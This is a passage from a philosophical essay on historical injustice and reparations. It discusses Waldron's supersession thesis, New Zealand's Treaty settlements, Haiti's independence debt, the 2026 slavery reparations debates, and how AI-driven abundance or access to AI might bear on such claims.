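Many people's first reaction to the supersession thesis is that it rewards theft if the thief holds on long enough. A government that wants a piece of land could seize it, move families in and wait until children are born there who know no other home.

Waldron addresses this objection through a current case, the settlements that Israel has built since 1967 in the territories it occupied in that year's war. He regards their establishment as undeniably unjust. He first answers that the passage of time alone changes nothing, and that changes in circumstances may make a wrong worse. While an act is still unjust, his thesis gives nobody a reason to tolerate it. Others should stop it and undo it, and if they can foresee supersession they have more reason to hurry, because the victims can foresee it too and will suffer more.

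He doubts that it is coming in this case. The settlers live within a day's walk of a state that would take them back, unlike raiders stranded at the last waterhole. But he thinks any injustice in the presence of Jewish settlers inside Israel itself lapsed long ago, because they and their descendants have nowhere to return to. He leaves open whether Palestinian refugees still have a right to come back.

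But if circumstances really have changed, Waldron argues that we should not deny it to deter the next thief. He compares such a denial to hanging an innocent man to frighten murderers, since it would deprive some people of what justice now requires for the sake of an effect on others.

The comparison is right about the child at the waterhole, who must have water whatever effect this has on future raiders. It is less persuasive about the raiders' other gains, since the owners can give the child water and still charge the raiders for the grazing. Meyer and Waligore suggest that we can also judge a public principle of justice partly by the behaviour it encourages. Waldron's later view of compensation helps him here, because a debt that grows every year makes waiting expensive, though this deters only thieves who expect somebody to collect the debt.

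### Who decides what has changed

Sanderson, a member of the Opaskwayak Cree Nation, objects that Waldron treats the injustice as history when governments are still wronging living Indigenous people. Canadian law supplies an example. Christie, in *The supersession of Indigenous understandings of justice and morals*, recounts how Canadian courts long held that Indigenous interests in land were too weak to count as property. In 1997 the Supreme Court decided in the Delgamuukw case that the Gitxsan and Wet'suwet'en could hold real title to parts of their territory, and that such title had existed since the Crown first asserted sovereignty. On the court's account, they had been owners throughout, but the law had refused to recognise it for more than a century.

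Waldron can reply that he never denied that the dispossession continues. He asks whether it is still unjust after so much else has changed, and calling it "ongoing" doesn't answer that. But Sanderson's objection prevents a common misuse of Waldron's thesis. Even if the changes since 1860 have overtaken a wrongful purchase made that year, they don't excuse a promise that a government broke last year. Sanderson also accepts that circumstances have changed, but draws the opposite conclusion from Waldron's, that putting things right will now be harder and somebody will probably have to make a sacrifice.

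Christie, a law professor and Indigenous scholar, declines to argue on Waldron's terms. In 1992 Waldron wrote that "everything depends on which circumstances are taken to be morally significant". His list of significant changes includes population, farm output and the growth of cities, which matter a great deal if justice is mainly about individual welfare and choice. Christie describes Indigenous societies that start instead from webs of responsibility among people and between people and the rest of nature. Someone who thinks this way might see a ploughed hillside as a further injury, whereas Waldron counts it as a reason to leave things as they are. Christie thinks that philosophers, knowingly or not, help the courts to push such ideas out of the discussion.

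Every theory of justice has to treat some changes as important and ignore others, so Christie's objection can't by itself show that Waldron's choice is wrong. It does show how much Waldron's conclusion depends on that choice. Hardly anyone, whatever their view of land, would let a child die of thirst beside a waterhole. But the further a case is from that kind of emergency, the more its result depends on assumptions that one of the parties may not share.

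### Doing justice now

Waldron argued in 1992 that historical claims give way only if there is an honest attempt to arrange things justly for the future, a condition that people who cite him sometimes forget. A society that makes no such attempt has nothing to offer in place of reparation.

Burke Hendrix argues in *Context, Equality, and Aboriginal Compensation Claims* that existing states don't meet this condition and won't in the foreseeable future, because their programmes of social justice are too weak and even the best would leave people free to inherit wealth. One version of Waldron's paper said that without a determination to do justice now, nothing stands against the claims except "the shabby apparatus of the title deed and the police barricade". Waldron cut the line from the version most people read, which Hendrix thinks was a bad mistake.

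Hendrix's point about inheritance is strong. In most countries a rich man's daughter can keep the fortune her grandfather made without showing that she needs it. It would be odd to apply the rule that only present need counts almost only to the descendants of people whose land was stolen. Waldron has since acknowledged that Indigenous peoples often have little choice but to claim their property in the terms everyone around them uses.

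A defender of Waldron could answer that New Zealand and Canada do have welfare states, which tax the rich and support the poor. Whether this is enough depends again on how much present justice requires. A welfare state may give everyone a decent minimum, or come near it, but no country is close to equal shares of wealth. So someone who thinks justice requires equality can't use supersession against a tribe's claim until the government has started redistributing everybody else's property.

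### What New Zealand has paid

Since the 1990s the New Zealand government has negotiated settlements with Māori tribes for breaches of the Treaty. These settlements mostly leave farms and homes with their current owners. According to Charity Data, which compiles figures from tribal annual reports, a settlement typically includes money, recognition of the tribe's ties to particular sites, and the right to make the first offer for government property that comes up for sale. This is roughly in line with Waldron's later view, which would favour compensation in place of restitution.

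Waikato-Tainui, a group of North Island tribes whose land the government confiscated after the wars of the 1860s, settled in 1995 for 170 million New Zealand dollars. Ngāi Tahu settled for the same sum in 1997, which is $5 for each of the 34 million acres. Charity Data puts the total value of the Ngāi Tahu settlement at $420 million, but even this is only about $12 an acre. Even without an exact valuation of the land, which makes up more than half the country, the settlement clearly paid a small fraction of the loss.

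The government had meant to spend no more than $1 billion, in 1994 dollars, on all the settlements. The two groups settled early and risked the government being more generous to those who held out, so each negotiated a relativity clause, which ties its settlement to the total. Waikato-Tainui's $170 million was 17 per cent of $1 billion. *Waikato-Tainui* (2025), published by Te Tari Whakatau, the government office responsible for the settlements, confirms that the group can ask for a payment every five years to keep its share at 17 per cent. The Ngāi Tahu share is 16.1 per cent, according to the office's *Ngāi Tahu* (2025), probably because $170 million was worth a little less by the time they signed.

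Total settlements passed $1 billion in 2012, and the NZ Herald reported a first payment of $138.5 million to the two groups together. Mark Solomon, who chaired Ngāi Tahu, said the tribe had always expected the government to go over its limit. Further payments followed in 2018 after a dispute about the 2012 calculation, according to the minister's announcement in Scoop's *Ngāi Tahu & Waikato-Tainui payments*.

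| New Zealand dollars | Waikato-Tainui | Ngāi Tahu |
|---|---|---|
| Original settlement | $170 million | $170 million |
| Guaranteed share of the total | 17% | 16.1% |
| December 2012 | $70 million | $68.5 million |
| December 2017 | $190 million | $180 million |
| 2018, after the dispute over 2012 | $16.6 million | $18.7 million |
| December 2022 | $101.5 million | $96.5 million |
| Top-ups so far | $378.1 million | $363.7 million |

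Without adjusting for inflation, the top-ups have come to more than twice the original sums, and they will probably continue. The government had signed 101 deeds by March 2025, about two-thirds of the number it expects (Te Tari Whakatau, *Annual Report 2024/25*, 2025), and it is still negotiating with other tribes (Te Tari Whakatau, *Quarterly report to 30 June 2026*, 2026).

Without the clauses, every tribe would have had a reason to let others settle first, and many elderly claimants would have died waiting. But if the government agrees to pay another tribe $100 million, it also owes about $17 million to Waikato-Tainui and $16.1 million to Ngāi Tahu. The settlement then costs it about $133 million, which gives it a reason to offer later tribes less. The clauses also tie the two tribes' payments to the total of all settlements rather than to what Māori lost, so if that total is a small fraction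 of the losses, 17 per cent of it is also a small fraction.

Restitution does sometimes happen. Nelson City Council's *Te Here-ā-Nuku (Nelson Tenths) explainer* describes an agreement that restores land and assets to a trust for the descendants of the original Māori owners. The claim concerned property and trust law, and the court made clear that it was not about a breach of the Treaty. The council notes that the facts are very specific and hard to repeat elsewhere. The descendants got land because they could show a trust, which gave them an ordinary legal right that courts enforce for everyone.

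### If water became plentiful again

The drought makes it just for the raiders to stay. If advanced AI made most goods plentiful, old claims might come back, or people might stop needing them. Nobody seems to have argued this through. *The Temporal Dimension of Justice* (Truccone, 2024) comes closest, discussing reparation in worlds that already distribute things fairly. It argues that reparative and distributive justice can and must fit together, but its cases are Latin American land and climate change. What follows is an inference from arguments mostly about water shortages.

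If supersession only suspends a claim, the claim should revive when there is enough for everyone again. The raid was unjust because it happened when there was enough for all. If rain refills the raiders' own waterhole, the reason for letting them stay is gone. Waldron required the owners to share at least until the others could move, which is compatible with the claim reviving but doesn't require it. Harrison allows that a debtor in desperate straits might apologise and reform its institutions now and pay when circumstances permit. On this view, a poor country that can't afford to compensate its Indigenous peoples today would have to start paying once AI had made it rich.

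Harrison also gives an argument on the other side. If resources are so abundant that both groups flourish throughout, the raid has injured nobody and the raiders owe no compensation. But losing the South Island did hurt Ngāi Tahu, and wealth that arrives in the 2030s can't undo the hunger of the 1870s. At most, abundance makes it less urgent to compensate their descendants.

So plenty would weaken both the debtor's excuse and the creditor's need. Suppose the fund for Ines and Tomas holds $120,000 instead of $12,000, while the two heirs' claims to the farm are still worth $8,000 together. If the fund pays the claims first, Tomas gets $56,000 instead of the $60,000 he would get if only need counted. He loses the same $4,000 as before, but that is now a fifteenth of his share instead of two-thirds. The main objection to paying the comfortable cousin was that it took money from someone poor,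 and this objection weakens as the fund grows.

It gets weaker only if the claims stay the same size. If the heirs were entitled to two-thirds of whatever the fund held, they would take $80,000 and leave Tomas with $20,000. New Zealand's clauses are also percentages, but they track what other tribes receive, not the country's wealth, so they are no precedent for this. A debt for a stolen farm doesn't grow because the debtor gets a windfall, unless the windfall came from the farm.

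In 1992 Waldron warned that giving tribes exclusive rights over their old land would leave many people hungry. If AI made food very cheap and greatly reduced the land needed to produce it, this reason against returning farms and forests would lose its force. It would still be wrong to turn people out of their homes in Christchurch, because AI can't create more land on the South Island. Tribes might even find it harder to buy land back, since richer people would bid against each other for the same acres. A tribe with a fixed sum of money could then buy less of its old territory each year.

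Even if AI creates plenty overall, many people may also be left short. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka expect the gains from transformative AI to go to few people. If they are right, a tenant on former tribal land may need that land as much as ever, while the company that owns the forest next door may not need the forest. Supersession through scarcity protects people who need what they hold, so it could still protect the tenant after it stopped protecting the company. A government also could not refuse claims today because AI will one day make everyone comfortable, since Waldron's condition requires an honest attempt at justice and a forecast does not meet it.

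A claimant who settles now may accept a small sum just before the money arrives. A clause like New Zealand's could deal with this if it were triggered by the government's revenue instead of its other settlements. The parties would agree on the full debt, and the government would pay what it could afford at first, then more whenever its revenue passed an agreed level, until the debt was paid. The claimants would get something while they were alive to use it, and the government would have less reason to plead poverty later.

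## Slavery and Haiti's independence debt: who is owed after many generations

New Zealand's government is compensating the tribes whose land it took, but after slavery ended in Haiti, the victims paid the former colonists. Haiti was a French sugar colony until the people enslaved there rebelled in 1791, beat the army that Napoleon sent against them and declared independence in 1804. In 1825 King Charles X of France sent warships with an offer to recognise Haiti in return for 150 million francs, and Haiti's president accepted. The money was to compensate former colonists for lost property, which under French law had included the people they enslaved.

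### What Haiti paid

France demanded five yearly instalments of 30 million francs, and the first was about six times the Haitian government's income that year. Haiti borrowed that instalment from French bankers, who kept 6 million francs as commission. Historians call the result the double debt, because Haiti now owed the bankers for money it had sent to the colonists. In 1838 France cut the remaining 120 million to 60 million, payable over 30 years.

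*The Ransom* (2022), a New York Times investigation, used archives to total Haiti's payments at 112 million francs over 64 years, or about $560 million in today's money. It estimates that Haiti lost about $21 billion if the money would have grown at the pace of Haiti's actual economy, or about $115 billion if Haiti would otherwise have grown as fast as the rest of Latin America. The table divides each figure among roughly 12 million Haitians.

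| What France would refund | Total | Per Haitian alive today |
|---|---|---|
| The payments, at today's prices | $560 million | $47 |
| Lost growth, at Haiti's own pace | $21 billion | $1,750 |
| Lost growth, at Latin America's pace | $115 billion | $9,600 |

The payments are the same in every row, but the totals differ about 200-fold because the baselines differ. The middle figure is probably too low, because the debt slowed the growth that the reporters used to measure its cost. The highest figure counts everything that held Haiti back as a cost of the debt, including dictators and an American occupation.

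In 2003 President Jean-Bertrand Aristide asked France for $21 billion, close to the reporters' lower estimate of lost growth, and France refused. Chigumadzi (2026) reports in *The Africa exception* that in May 2026 Emmanuel Macron became the first French president to use the word "reparations" in public, but avoided the question of returning the indemnity.

Apart from the amount, Haiti's claim is unusually simple. The state that paid and the state that collected both still exist, so nobody has to trace descendants to work out who should receive a refund. But a refund would cover only what France charged Haitians for their freedom, not the slavery that came before.

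### The wider claims in 2026

On 25 March 2026 the UN General Assembly declared the trafficking and enslavement of Africans the gravest crime against humanity. The vote was 123 to 3. Argentina, Israel and the United States voted against, and 52 states abstained (UN News, *UN resolution urges reparations for slavery’s ‘historical wrongs’*, 2026), including Britain and the members of the European Union (Dawn, *UN terms African slave trade gravest crime against humanity*, 2026). Such resolutions carry political weight but do not bind states. The supporters invited governments to consider apologising and paying into a reparations fund, but named no amount (University of Padova Human Rights Centre, *The transatlantic slave trade recognized as the gravest crime against humanity*, 2026).

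The African Union made 2025 its year of reparations and extended the theme to a decade, from 2026 to 2035. In June Ghana hosted a conference in Accra to plan the next steps. The delegates agreed on aims and measures but did not define reparations. Tadesse Simie Metekia of the Institute for Security Studies in Pretoria complains in allAfrica's *Beyond Africa* (2026) that the lack of a definition lets critics attack one measure, usually cash, as if it were the whole idea.

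At the same conference Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, presented a new version of the Caribbean Community's ten-point plan for reparations, first published in 2014. The region's heads of government approved the new version in July. They want a full apology, debt cancellation and money. The list of those who should pay, quoted by Duncan in *What is in the Caribbean's new slavery reparations manifesto?*, includes "enslaving nations, monarchies, churches", companies and families.

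At a meeting of Commonwealth leaders in Antigua in November, Britain agreed to "structured, time-bound, inclusive and good-faith" talks on the harms of the slave trade (Lloyd and Lynch, 2026, *UK agrees to ‘time-bound’ talks on ‘historical harms’ of slave trade*). But the British government has ruled out financial reparations, and the talks have no timetable yet, according to New Vision's *UK to hold talks on harms of slave trade* (2026). Commonwealth leaders had already agreed in 2024 that the "time has come" for a conversation, MyJoyOnline reported, and Britain had ruled out paying then too. The campaign has gained much recognition in those two years, but Britain has not paid any money.

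### What the Caribbean governments ask for on technology

The original plan included technology transfer. Its drafters argued that European states should share science because Caribbean countries had come to independence "technologically and scientifically ill-equipped" (quoted by Prensa Latina). In the new version this has become a right to sovereignty and development, with a focus on technology, innovation and entrepreneurship. *It's not just about the money* (Nelson, 2026) and *CARICOM Reparation claims* (Morgan, 2026) both describe the new plan point by point, and neither mentions AI.

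A demand for access to AI would fit this point, because AI is an obvious thing to ask for if colonial policy kept a country from building its own industry. But Morgan, a Jamaican trade specialist, points out that technology transfer involves private companies around the world. Britain could pay for computing time or licences but couldn't hand over the leading models, because they belong mostly to companies in the United States, which voted against the UN resolution.

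If Britain provided AI as repayment, it would have no more right to set conditions than a thief returning a stolen car, except perhaps for safety rules. The thief may reasonably keep the keys until the owner is sober, and Britain could likewise insist on the safety rules it applies to its own citizens and companies, but no stricter ones.

Africa has about 30 per cent of the world's known critical minerals, which AI infrastructure needs. Chigumadzi proposes refusing access to them until reparations are paid. This might work, but as a bargaining position it would work equally well for a country with cobalt and no history of injustice, and it would not help Haiti.

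### A price for transatlantic slavery

Haiti's payments are documented, but the sum owed for slavery itself has to be built entirely from estimates. The best-known attempt is *Quantification of Reparations for Transatlantic Chattel Slavery* (2023), by economists at the Brattle Group, an American consultancy. They estimated how many people were enslaved in each territory and for how long, then put a price on each kind of harm: lost life and unpaid labour, lost liberty, injury, mental anguish and sexual violence. The Caribbean governments' demand for compensation lists the same harms in almost the same words. Finally, the economists added interest to bring the amounts up to the present. After centuries, interest accounts for much of the total, as it did with the Black Hills.

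One estimate puts the harm during slavery at $77 trillion to $108 trillion and adds about $23 trillion for the period after emancipation, based mainly on present-day gaps in wealth. The total is $100 trillion to $131 trillion. Britain's share is about $24 trillion, or roughly six years of British output.

A windfall at the threshold of 1 per cent of gross world product would be about $1.2 trillion a year. Even if AI companies gave away all of it and no further interest accrued, paying the Brattle total would take 83 to 109 years, and nothing would be left during that time for people whose ancestors were not enslaved.

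The inputs are uncertain too. The new Caribbean plan includes an estimate that traffickers carried 20 million Africans across the Atlantic (Duncan 2026, *Barbados prime minister announces manifesto for slavery reparations*). The standard estimate, from the Trans-Atlantic Slave Trade Database, is about 12.5 million, of whom 10.7 million survived the crossing. Prices for anguish or lost liberty depend even more on judgment, because no market has ever set them.

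The estimate is more useful for comparing claims than for setting the amount to be paid. When a bankrupt company can't pay all its creditors, a court pays each the same fraction of what they are owed. A fund could treat claims from slavery the same way, paying, for example, one cent on the dollar. Even that would cost $1 trillion or more, and the claimants would have to agree on how much each was owed.

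### Debts that outlive the people who made them

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, is open to a formal apology but holds that British people today can't be personally liable for the slave trade, according to Black Agenda Report's *Reparations for Whom?* (2026). Nearly everyone would agree that they are not guilty, but people often pay debts through their governments without being guilty of anything. When Britain abolished slavery in its colonies in the 1830s, it borrowed money to compensate the owners. Taxpayers finished repaying that debt only in 2015, so people born long after 1835 helped pay for it, including descendants of the enslaved.

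One could object that the lenders had a contract and the enslaved did not. The philosopher Janna Thompson responds to this kind of objection in *Taking Responsibility for the Past* (2002). A nation makes treaties and takes loans that it expects later generations to honour. Its present members rely on this practice when they make their own commitments, so they can't fairly refuse the obligations they inherited. Thompson holds that these include repairing the wrongs of earlier members, since a nation that allows itself to ignore its old wrongs isn't taking its promises seriously either. Otherwise a state could escape a debt by refusing to acknowledge it for long enough.

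Her argument works well for states, and fairly well for churches and companies that still exist. Darity, Craemer and colleagues (2024), in *Black Reparations in the United States, 2024*, add that a new regime is responsible for the wrongs of the one it replaced, as they think South Africa is for apartheid. West Germany agreed in 1952 to pay for the Nazis' crimes, and Germany has since paid more than 80 billion euros to survivors, heirs and others. The case is weakest against families, who are also on the Caribbean governments' list. An heir normally owes no more than the estate was worth, and most descendants of slave traders inherited nothing that anyone could now trace. Whether people owe something just because they benefited is a separate question, which climate negotiators have debated at length.

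European governments mostly rely on a legal argument instead. Germany recognises its killing of the Ovaherero and Nama in what is now Namibia as genocide, but denies a duty to pay reparations because international law at the time gave no right to them, according to Human Rights Watch's *African Caribbean Summit Should Address Reparations* (2025). The Caribbean governments answer that crimes against humanity have no statute of limitations, and cite a 1968 UN convention, as Village Voice News (2026) reports. This doesn't address Germany's argument, which is that no legal claim existed in the first place, not that one has expired. In September 2026 Jamaica took up the harder question of whether enslavement was legal, asking King Charles to refer it to the Privy Council, which is still Jamaica's highest court.

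The law of the time matters less to the moral question, because the slave-trading states wrote it and Thompson's argument doesn't depend on it.

### Descendants who would not otherwise exist

Even if the debtor still exists, living descendants may seem to have lost nothing. The philosopher Derek Parfit described this difficulty, the non-identity problem, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Who gets born depends on who meets whom and when they conceive. If a man's ancestors had never been kidnapped, they would have met other people in other places, and he would never have been born.

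Meyer illustrates the problem in *Reparations and Symbolic Restitution* with Robert, a modern descendant of slaves. On the usual definition, an act harms Robert only if it leaves him worse off than he would otherwise have been. Robert would not have existed without the slave trade, so on this definition it can't have harmed him, however much it harmed his ancestors.

Meyer's best reply to Parfit's problem is that each generation suffers a new wrong when the previous one is not compensated. Suppose a government owes a man $50,000 for a wrong and does not pay. If it had paid when his daughter was five, he would have spent $10,000 on her schooling. She exists either way, so Parfit's problem does not arise, and the failure to pay her father has cost her $10,000. If nobody compensates her, her own son will lose something in the same way, and so on down the generations.

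The argument depends on the payment coming after the daughter's birth, because if the government had paid ten years earlier, her parents might have had a different child. So it can count only what each generation has lost since it was born, which is usually much less than the original debt. Meyer adds that the claim will probably weaken over time, as descendants' lives depend more on their own choices and those of the generations in between. He thinks it is still strong for Palestinian refugees, most of whom are children or grandchildren of the people who were expelled. In the case of slavery, six or more generations have passed.

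Morgan similarly objects to blaming slavery and colonial rule for everything that has gone wrong in Jamaica since 1962, as if its own governments bore no responsibility. That is a fair point about how much Britain owes, but it doesn't cancel the debt. The point is weaker for Haiti, whose early governments had to make their choices while paying France.

Byas argues that heirs inherit the unpaid claim itself, which avoids Parfit's problem. Suppose the seizure of the farm drove Ines's grandparents to the city, where her mother was born and later met her father. Without the seizure, Ines would not exist. But her claim is that the government owed her grandparents money and that she is their heir, so she doesn't need to show that the seizure made her life worse. Someone who inherits the right to collect an ordinary debt doesn't have to prove that they would have been born if the debtor had paid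 on time. Darity and colleagues use this argument for Black Americans, arguing that slaveholders' heirs inherited what slaves had earned while the law shut out the slaves' own heirs.

The inherited claim keeps its full size over the generations but requires a creditor, an amount and a line of heirs. The claim for later harm can be made without these, but it shrinks over time. Campaigners often present the two as one claim, which makes the case seem to have the strengths of both.

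Meyer also replies by changing the definition of harm. Under his definition, an act harms people if it leaves them below some decent minimum, whoever they are. If slavery is part of the reason Robert is poor, it has harmed him. But if Robert is comfortable, he has no claim, and a poor man without enslaved ancestors would need help just as much. This keeps the language of reparation but makes claims depend mostly on present need.

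Meyer thinks that we can still have duties to people after they die, such as keeping a promise made to a dying friend, and that one of these duties is to give them the reputation they deserve. So a state may owe the enslaved an apology and a truthful history even if it owes their descendants no money.

### Who may speak for the descendants

Darity and colleagues adopt a three-part definition of reparations: the wrongdoer admits responsibility, makes redress, and reaches closure with the victims, who agree to make no further claims. Closure requires someone with the authority to agree on the victims' behalf. The Sioux have tribal governments but are still divided about who may settle. The descendants of enslaved Africans live in dozens of countries and have no common institution to do this for them.

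The African Union and the Caribbean Community have proposed a Global Reparations Fund, which Africa would manage. The Institute for Security Studies' *Can the AU's Reparations Agenda Speak for All Afro-Descendants?* (2026) describes resistance to the African Union's agenda. In April 2026, the New York chapter of the American Descendants of Slavery Advocacy Foundation objected to foreigners representing it. Its claims concern slavery in the United States and the dispossession that followed, and a payment to African governments would not address either. The Congressional Black Caucus, however, endorsed the UN resolution and praised the African Union's leadership.

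This is more awkward because some African rulers and merchants captured and sold other Africans. Leaders in Benin and Uganda have apologised, but the African Union has not. Metekia argues that Europe can't wait for such an apology before making its own, because each party answers for what it did. That's right about apologies, but a descendant in Alabama might still object if the successors of people who sold her ancestors managed her compensation.

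Caribbean governments have a better mandate because the descendants themselves elected them. John Mussington and Keston Perry, writing in Black Agenda Report, doubt that this is enough. They accuse politicians who demand reparations abroad of dispossessing the descendants of enslaved people on the island of Barbuda, who hold land in common. A government with a valid claim against Britain may still manage the proceeds badly. Haiti, whose claim is the clearest, went years without an elected president after gunmen killed Jovenel Moïse in 2021.

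Paying individuals would bypass governments but raise the question of how ancestry should affect each person's payment. Everyone has 64 ancestors six generations back, and if each couple had two children, each of those ancestors would have 64 descendants today. If each enslaved ancestor left an unpaid claim of $640,000, split equally among them, someone with one such ancestor would inherit $10,000 and someone with 64 would inherit $640,000.

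William Darity and Kirsten Mullen reject this kind of accounting in *From Here to Equality* (2020). They would pay Americans who have at least one ancestor enslaved in the United States and who have identified as Black on official documents for at least 12 years. Their claim also covers segregation and later discrimination, which didn't depend on how many of a person's ancestors were enslaved. The rule is workable, but the payments would largely be for what happened after slavery.

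### Building instead of repaying

*Reconsidering Reparations* (2022), by the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò, argues that slavery and colonialism built a world order that still sends advantages to some places and disadvantages to others, where they accumulate. On what he calls the constructive view, reparation is mainly the project of building a just order in its place, rather than the settling of an account. The project includes unconditional cash payments and a great deal of climate finance, and it aims at the future distribution of power and security. It does not require calculating what any particular person's life would have been like without the slave trade.

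Catherine Lu, in *Justice and Reconciliation in World Politics* (2017), distinguishes justice between wrongdoers and their victims from what she calls structural justice. Colonial crimes depended on institutions, laws and habits that made them possible, and many of these outlasted the criminals. Punishing or charging the criminals leaves the institutions in place. When everyone directly involved is dead, less remains to settle between them, but everyone who takes part in the institutions still has a duty to reform them. That includes people in formerly colonised countries, whose own elites sometimes helped the colonisers.

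For AI, this approach would put more weight on who owns the systems and who makes the rules for them than on a payment from the profits. A country might gain more from a permanent vote on how AI companies distribute access than from one large transfer. The approach also makes it less pressing to settle who speaks for the people owed, because nobody has to sign away a claim.

The difficulty is that history now matters less. If Táíwò's just order existed, it would presumably protect a poor country whether or not it had been colonised. The past would help show which institutions to suspect, and in his view it would also affect who bears the burden of replacing them. But once the new order was in place, nobody would receive more because of what happened to their ancestors.

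Haiti's case shows gaps in both the view that past debts should be repaid and the view that present rules should be reformed. If France refunded $21 billion, Haiti would still face the same lenders and trade rules, and some of the money would soon leave the country. If those rules became fair instead, Haitians would be much better off, but France would still have the 112 million francs it collected from them for their freedom. Someone who cares only about reform can regret this, but needs the older idea of a debt to say that France should give the money back.

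## Two equally poor countries, only one of them wronged

Haiti is poor and France wronged it, so we can't tell from its case how much either fact should matter on its own. To separate them, we can imagine two countries, Pellar and Dorran, each with 10 million people, an average income of $2,000 a year, the same distribution of income and a life expectancy of 62. A child born today can expect much the same life in either. For a century an empire forced the people of Pellar to dig silver and shipped it home. Nobody wronged Dorran, but its rains kept failing, and each drought used up whatever farmers had saved since the last one.

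The same empire took just as much silver from a third country, Riva, which has since grown rich, with an average income of $60,000 and a life expectancy of 82. Ireland is a close real example. English governments conquered it and confiscated most of the land that Catholics owned, and about a million people died there under British rule in the famine of the 1840s. Today Ireland is one of the richest countries in Europe, although the profits that foreign companies book there make its people look richer than they are.

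Suppose an AI fund has $30 billion to give away, and historians value the silver at $15 billion for each plundered country.

| Rule for dividing $30 billion | Pellar (poor, plundered) | Dorran (poor, drought) | Riva (rich, plundered) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present disadvantage | $15 billion | $15 billion | $0 |
| Past takings | $15 billion | $0 | $15 billion |

Pellar is in Ines's position and gets $1,500 per person under either rule. The choice of rule affects only Dorran and Riva, as it affected only Tomas and the comfortable cousin.

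### Chosen and unchosen luck

Luck egalitarians would divide the money by present disadvantage. Knight (2013), in *Luck Egalitarianism*, traces the name to Elizabeth Anderson, who coined it in 1999 for a family of theories she was criticizing. Larry Temkin gave the usual statement of the idea: it is bad, because unfair, for some people to be worse off than others through no fault of their own. G. A. Cohen added "or choice" because he took "fault" to mean moral fault. A woman who leaves a banking job to paint has done nothing wrong, but she chose the lower income.

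Most luck egalitarians use a distinction drawn by Ronald Dworkin, who denied being one himself. Option luck is "how deliberate and calculated gambles turn out", as when someone buys shares and the price falls. Brute luck comes from risks nobody chose to run, as when a meteorite hits a house. On this view, justice requires compensation only for bad brute luck, provided everyone had a fair start.

Richard Arneson and G. A. Cohen disagree about what people should have equal chances of getting. Arneson's answer is welfare, meaning the satisfaction of preferences. He thinks people should face equally good prospects and be equally able to make use of them, but that nobody owes compensation to those who then squander theirs. Cohen counts resources as well. In his example, Tiny Tim is so cheerful that he needs little to be happy, but he still has a claim to a wheelchair.

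On Cohen's broader measure, Pellar and Dorran might not be equally badly off. If the empire also melted down Pellar's shrines, its people have lost something that income figures don't measure, and they might deserve more than the people of Dorran. But they would deserve just as much if an earthquake had destroyed the shrines.

In a country, the people who suffer from a gamble may not be the ones who took it. Suppose Dorran's government knew the droughts were coming and spent the irrigation budget on a stadium. A girl born there ten years later had no part in that gamble, so to her a bad government is as much brute luck as bad weather. A luck egalitarian fund could therefore rarely cut a country's share because of its rulers' mistakes. Knight would now go further. According to Duff's review, *Leaving Nothing to Chance by Carl Knight*, his 2025 book argues that the state should also make up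 for chosen bad luck, such as gambling losses.

Luck egalitarians give Riva nothing extra for the wrong done to it because they compare people with one another, not with the lives they would have led if the empire had stayed away. They therefore don't have to guess what those lives would have been like, and that guesswork is what makes old claims so hard to value.

In *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice* (Cohen, 1989), Cohen wrote that the main egalitarian impulse is to remove the influence of both exploitation and brute luck on who has what. Both aims support helping Pellar, but they conflict in Riva's case, since undoing the effects of the plunder would make a rich country richer and widen the gap with Dorran. His example of exploitation concerns present burdens. A man buys his food at an expensive shop to avoid walking to the market, and other people pay to keep him as well off as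 they are. So Cohen's remark doesn't commit him to paying Riva, though it does show that an egalitarian can object to more than bad luck.

### The accident of birth

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh apply luck egalitarianism to advanced technology. They start from the fact that a child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times as likely to die before the age of five as one born in a high-income country. Nobody chooses a birthplace, so on Temkin's principle this is unfair, and luckier people have some responsibility to reduce the unfairness. Access to inventions such as the steam engine and electricity has done much to determine which countries prosper, so sharing the gains from AI would be an effective way to meet that responsibility, especially since large transfers of money are not happening.

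The argument applies to everyone, even after their basic needs are met, so a child in Pellar has the same claim as a child in Dorran. It includes little about why some countries are poor, which Gabriel and Kasirzadeh count as a strength because critics can't refute it by disputing the history.

The step from unfairness to responsibility is the most open to attack. Someone who agrees with Nozick can accept that a short life in Dorran is a misfortune and still deny that strangers owe anything for it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that fairness matters in ordinary moral life, and that duties of justice can have several sources at once. This may not persuade the sceptic, who would still accept that Pellar has a claim if the empire's heirs hold Pellar's silver. Blomfield (2021), in *Reparations and Egalitarianism*, notes that egalitarians sometimes defend reparations for this reason when arguing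 with people who see nothing wrong with inequality itself.

### Whether fair shares make reparations redundant

If a fund brought Pellar up to everyone else's level, there might seem to be nothing left to repair. Blomfield, who defends reparations, calls this the redundancy thesis. It holds that forward-looking principles of equality, together with the relevant facts, are enough to establish every claim of justice that people have today. On this view, history may explain how an inequality arose or help officials find it, but it never gives anyone an additional claim.

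The philosopher Leif Wenar argues that claims for reparation have force only where they overlap with fair distribution. If Black and white Americans became equal in wealth, power and prospects, he says, paying reparations for slavery would upset a fair distribution. And if the worst-off Americans happened to be white, he expects most egalitarians would oppose making them even poorer to compensate better-off Black Americans.

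That conclusion doesn't follow. Most people would also refuse to take a bankrupt's last meal to pay a creditor, but the creditor is still owed the money. Much of the example's force comes from making the poorest people pay. Suppose instead that the empire's successor is richer than Riva and still has the silver in its treasury. Many people who agree with Wenar about the poor white citizens would then hesitate to say that Riva has no claim.

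*Equal Opportunity, Not Reparations* (2024) makes the stronger claim that equal opportunity "strictly dominates" reparations. In game theory, one option strictly dominates another if it does better whatever else happens. The essay argues that equal opportunity would put right everything that reparations would, and more, without the new injustices that reparations would cause, and that it would be more efficient and feasible.

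This is persuasive for Dorran, because reparations would do nothing for it. But something might still be lost, because people in Riva already have good opportunities, and equal opportunity would leave their silver in the empire's treasury. Hendrix's objection to Waldron also applies, because the comparison is with fully achieved equal opportunity, and existing states are not close to providing the justice that is supposed to replace the old claims.

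### What an equal payment can leave out

The philosopher Charles Mills pointed out that giving someone $20 out of pity is not the same as repaying $20 borrowed last month. *Reparations for White Supremacy?* (Page, 2022) builds on this example in defending reparations for Black Americans, a demand the legal scholar Graham Hughes summed up in 1968 as "You owe us something. Please pay your debt." Page also draws on the philosopher Bernard Boxill, who argued that a wrongdoer treats the victim as someone whose interests don't matter, and does so again by refusing to admit the wrong. If the fund sends Pellar and Dorran the same cheque and the same letter, it tells the people of Pellar that they were unlucky, when the empire robbed them.

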